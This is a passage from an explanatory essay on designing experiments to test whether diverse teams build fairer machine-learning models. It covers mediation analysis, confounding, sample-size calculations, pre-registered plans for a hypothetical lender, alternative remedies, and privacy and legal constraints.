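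The calculation assumes that changing the team affects only noticing, but it may affect later steps too. Karpowitz, Preece and Stoddard (2020), in *Strength in Numbers*, randomly varied the gender makeup of semester-long teams on an American accounting programme. Teammates saw a team's only woman as less influential than women on mostly female teams, even after the researchers allowed for women's share of each team. If managers approved only 16 per cent of what the lender's new team raised, its chance of a repair would fall back to 0.024, and the whole gain would disappear.

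### What mediation analysis can show

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step, the mediator. In the simple linear case, as *Applying causal mediation methods to clinical trial data* sets out, the total effect has two parts:

|total effect = ab + c|

Here a is the effect of the team's makeup on the mediator, b is the effect of the mediator on the outcome, and c is the effect of the team's makeup on the outcome by every other route. If mixed teams raise two more objections per project (a = 2) and each objection cuts the gap in wrongful rejections by half a point (b = 0.5), the indirect effect is a × b = 1 point. If the gap falls by 1.5 points in total, the other half point came by other routes (c = 0.5), perhaps because mixed teams collected better data.

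A longer chain has more terms to multiply. If each of the two objections leads to an average of 0.25 approved changes, and each change cuts the gap by 2 points, the indirect effect is 2 × 0.25 × 2, or 1 point again. Multiplying gives the wrong answer if, for example, a tenth objection has less effect than the first.

Medical researchers use the method to find out why a treatment failed. Lee, Herbert and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials*, analysed a rehabilitation programme for people with broken ankles that had not improved their leg function. They estimated that going from low to high physical activity would raise function by 8.7 points on an 80-point scale, but the programme hadn't made patients more active. Other ways of increasing physical activity could still be worth trying. Similarly, if a diversity initiative failed without changing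 the number of objections, we would learn little about whether objections improve models.

Lee and colleagues also examined a successful exercise programme for people with hand arthritis. About a quarter of the benefit seemed to come from a stronger grip. But they calculated that moderate confounding, meaning some unmeasured factor that affected both grip and hand function, would wipe out this result, even though the trial was randomised.

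Randomising the makeup of teams leaves the same weakness. It makes mixed and uniform teams similar on average in other respects, so researchers can estimate how composition affects the number of objections. But it doesn't randomise the objections themselves. A conscientious team leader, for example, may encourage criticism and also check the data twice. Teams with more objections would then build fairer models partly because of the extra checks, and researchers would overestimate the effect of the objections.

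Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, illustrates the problem using an imaginary experiment in which randomly chosen students take weekly quizzes. Suppose two students study for the same number of hours, but only one has quizzes. The student without quizzes studied just as much without being pushed, so she probably likes mathematics more and will do better in the exam. Comparing students with equal hours therefore makes the quizzes look useless or even harmful, and makes extra study appear to explain more of the quizzes' benefit than it does. In a simulation by Simonsohn, the analysis attributed all of the effect to a mediator that carried none of it.

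A uniform team that raises as many objections as a mixed one may have an unusually good leader. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) shows that when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no, randomising the treatment alone can't establish even whether the indirect effect is positive or negative without further assumptions.

They recommend also randomising the mediator or, where that is impossible, randomly encouraging it. Researchers can't force people to have genuine objections, but they could ask a random half of the mixed teams and a random half of the uniform ones to spend ten minutes naming ways the model might fail. This works only if the exercise affects the model solely by producing objections. If it also makes people take fairness more seriously, the estimate will be wrong. The result would also apply mainly to teams that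 respond to such encouragement, not to those that would raise objections anyway or never would.

### A trial with whole teams

In a trial of team diversity, the unit is the whole team, because its members build one model together and influence one another. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) warns against counting people who share a setting as independent. Four classrooms of 30 students may provide only as much information as 40 to 60 independent students.

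Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. To compare two equal groups of teams, they then need roughly this many in each group:

|teams per group = 15.7 / d²|

Here d is the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. Halving d quadruples the number of teams needed. The table rounds up to whole teams, and the last column assumes teams of four.

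| Difference (d) | Teams per group | People in the whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 504 |
| 0.3 | 175 (174.4 before rounding) | 1,400 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 3,144 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 12,560 |

The loan experiment with 27 student pairs could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 or more, well above the 0.8 that researchers conventionally call large. Researchers who overestimate the effect also risk recruiting too few teams. If they expect a difference of 0.5 and recruit 63 teams per group, but the real difference is 0.3, they have only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting it. A small pilot's estimate of the difference is too unreliable to plan from. Naqvi and colleagues recommend using pilots to learn how much results vary and how many participants drop out.

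Real effects may be small. Shan (2026), in *Gender Diversity Improves Performance but Reinforces Gendered Roles*, randomly assigned 3,060 new university students to mixed or single-gender study groups. Mixed groups raised first-year grades by about 0.10 standard deviations and reduced the dropout rate by 6 percentage points. But women in these groups tended to coordinate and ask questions, while men competed and explained. A trial with engineers should therefore record who says what, because the people with relevant experience in a mixed team could end up asking questions while others supply the answers.

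Trials of a useful size are possible with students. *Leadership and Team Dynamics in Gender-Diverse Teams* describes a 2025 trial in which researchers randomised the gender makeup of small teams, with about 900 students in total. But the trial lasted three days, and the students were first-year undergraduates, not engineers.

Even a well-run trial may find an effect without explaining it. Hoogendoorn, Oosterbeek and van Praag (2013), in *The Impact of Gender Diversity on the Performance of Business Teams*, assigned 550 students in Amsterdam to 45 teams with varying shares of women. Each team ran a real company for a year. Teams with equal numbers of women and men had higher sales and profits than mostly male ones. The researchers looked for signs that mixed teams had more complementary skills, learned more from one another, monitored one another better or had less conflict, but found no support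 for any of these explanations. With only 43 teams in the analysis, they could easily have missed a mechanism with a modest effect.

A full mediation analysis can require a large sample. *Required sample size to detect mediation in 3-level implementation studies* simulated thousands of studies of people in groups within organisations, and none with fewer than 40 organisations had an adequate chance of detecting an indirect effect at the organisational level.

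Measuring an early step directly takes far fewer teams than measuring a later one. With the invented figures for the lender, it would take about 36 teams per group to show that mixed teams notice the fault more often (0.5 against 0.2), but about 480 per group to show that they repair it more often (0.06 against 0.024). A small trial could therefore test the claim about noticing, but its result would not prove that mixed teams build fairer products.

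### Choosing the task and the measure

The task should allow the pathway under test to operate. In the Columbia experiment, engineers worked alone to a fixed specification. A new trial could give half its mixed teams and half its uniform teams a similar specification, and let the others change what the model predicts and which data it uses. If experience helps mainly when people can question the design, mixed teams should have a larger advantage among the teams that can change it. Detecting a difference between the two advantages takes about four times as many teams as detecting an overall advantage of the same size.

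Researchers could vary discussion in the same way, by letting some teams talk while members of other teams work separately and submit lists of concerns for the researchers to combine. If mixed teams produce better lists without talking, the cognitive pathway is the likely reason. An advantage that appears only after discussion is harder to interpret, because it could come from information elaboration or just from one person passing on knowledge to the person writing the code. Collecting private lists before the discussion would show whether anyone already knew about the fault. Members also need to meet face to face or learn something about one another, since information elaboration depends partly on visible differences.

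Everyone should agree on the measure of fairness before seeing any results. If 800 of 1,000 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 600 of 1,000 in another, a perfect model would approve exactly those people. It would have a 20-point gap in approval rates but no gap in wrongful rejections, so a lender that chose its measure afterwards could report either a serious bias or none. Testing many measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent measures, each tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵).

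When a team can't agree on a measure, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest discussing proposed actions instead of underlying values, because people with different values often support the same action. An engineer who wants equal approval rates and another who wants equal error rates could both agree to stop counting club payments as debts. Researchers testing the pathway can let teams set their own goals and still score every model by one measure they chose in advance.

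### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes who is on a team, and researchers can study the effects. Hoogendoorn and colleagues describe three studies of Norway's quota for women on company boards, which forced companies to replace about 30 per cent of their directors on average. The first found that the quota reduced companies' value, the second was inconclusive about its effect on long-term profits, and the third found that share prices rose at some companies when the government announced the quota. The first study attributed the loss to the new directors' youth and inexperience, so the quota had changed more than the boards' gender balance.

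The retreat from diversity programmes in 2025 has a drawback as a natural experiment. Meta ended several programmes at once, so it would be hard to attribute a later change in its products to any one of them.

Review rotas could offer a cleaner comparison. If a company assigns reviewers to new models by rota, whether a model gets a mixed or a uniform panel depends largely on when it comes up for review. The company could compare how many faults each kind of panel reports and how many of those lead to changes, without reassigning anyone for the study. It would have to check that managers don't time their submissions to get a lenient panel.

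### What to write down before starting

Most organisations won't run a trial, but any of them can write a one-page plan. The lender's might look like this.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The model rejects 30% of club members who would repay, and 15% of other applicants who would repay |
| At which stage does it arise? | Deciding how the model treats payments in bank statements |
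| Which concept of diversity applies? | Normic, because people who use the clubs have been missing from the team; at least two of the six members should know the clubs well |
| Which step should change? | Noticing |
| What authority does the team have? | It can delay the release by up to four weeks to test a change |
| What will the lender measure? | Faults that members list privately, and the gap in wrongful rejections |
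| What would count as failure? | After a year, members list no more faults than before, or the gap is still above 10 points |

To fill in the first row, the lender has to know how many rejected applicants would have repaid. It can estimate this by lending to a small random sample of the people its model would reject, and accepting some losses.

Recording both results helps the lender decide what to do next. If members list more faults but the gap stays the same, the lender should look at who speaks up and what managers approve instead of recruiting more people. If the gap closes but members list no more faults, something else probably fixed the model, and the lender shouldn't credit the initiative. Setting the 10-point limit in advance also stops managers from calling a drop from 15 points to 14 a success.

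### Comparison with other remedies

You can use the same map to compare a diversity initiative with other ways to fix the fault. The figures below are again invented, and "reporting" covers both staff speaking up and reports from outsiders.

| Option | Noticing | Reporting | Approval | Working fix | Chance of a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old team | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Old team with better data | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.3% |
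| More diverse team | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6% |
| More diverse team with more authority | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Outside audit | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Paid panel of club members | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14.4% |

Different figures would change how the options rank, but the lender can see which step each one improves. An audit could show that the model wrongly rejects too many people in certain neighbourhoods, but not why. Club members would quickly recognise the cause if someone first explained how the model uses bank statements. A new colleague would be there when the team made its next design decision, but the auditors and the panel would not. The lender would have hired somebody anyway, so the fair comparison is between the price of an audit or a panel and the extra cost of recruiting more widely, not a full salary.

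Better data may be deliberately unrepresentative. If 2 per cent of applicants use savings clubs, a representative sample of 10,000 contains only 200 of them, perhaps too few for the model to learn how reliably they repay. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that sampling in proportion to the population can make a model perform worse for small groups, so the lender might collect 2,000 examples from club members instead. The lender could also send club members' applications to a loan officer who understands the clubs. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite research in which the combined performance of a model and human experts improved when the experts took the cases that were difficult for the model.

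These remedies can also support one another. A team member who knows about the clubs might suggest consulting the panel or buying the extra data. A lender with many similar projects could randomly assign each one an audit, a panel or neither, then compare the gaps in wrongful rejections a year later.

### Privacy, the law and workforce records

Testing a pathway requires personal information that people may not want their employer to have. Magalhães and colleagues asked students about sexual orientation only after the task because they thought it wrong to expect people to disclose it on request. This protected the students, but the researchers could not balance the groups in advance. Removing names isn't enough in a small team. If a report lists four objections raised by the one team with a disabled member, everyone in the office knows whose team it was. An outside researcher could hold the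 identity data and publish only results that combine many teams.

American employers may not use race or sex to decide who gets which work, so deliberately forming all-male and mixed teams of employees could be unlawful. They could instead assign everyone to teams at random, without considering identity. If 30 per cent of the engineers are women, about 24 per cent of teams of four will have no women by chance, and about 35 per cent will have at least two. This requires a larger trial, because getting 63 all-male teams takes about 260 teams in total. A company could also keep its existing teams and randomise something else on the map, such as the power to delay a release.

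Hiring for knowledge of savings clubs rather than for ethnicity can still raise legal questions. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80 per cent of another's suggests possible discrimination. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga stress that this figure alone can't determine whether an employer discriminated, because that depends on how the employer made its decisions. The lender should therefore be able to show that the job requires the knowledge it tests applicants for.

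Few companies have enough comparable teams to run their own trial, and outside researchers will have less data if the EEOC ends its annual workforce reports. Companies could partly replace those reports by keeping records in a shared format and giving them to a university. They could pool trials in the same way. Twenty-one companies with six teams each would supply the 126 teams needed to detect a difference of 0.5, if they all used the same task and measure and each had both mixed and uniform teams.
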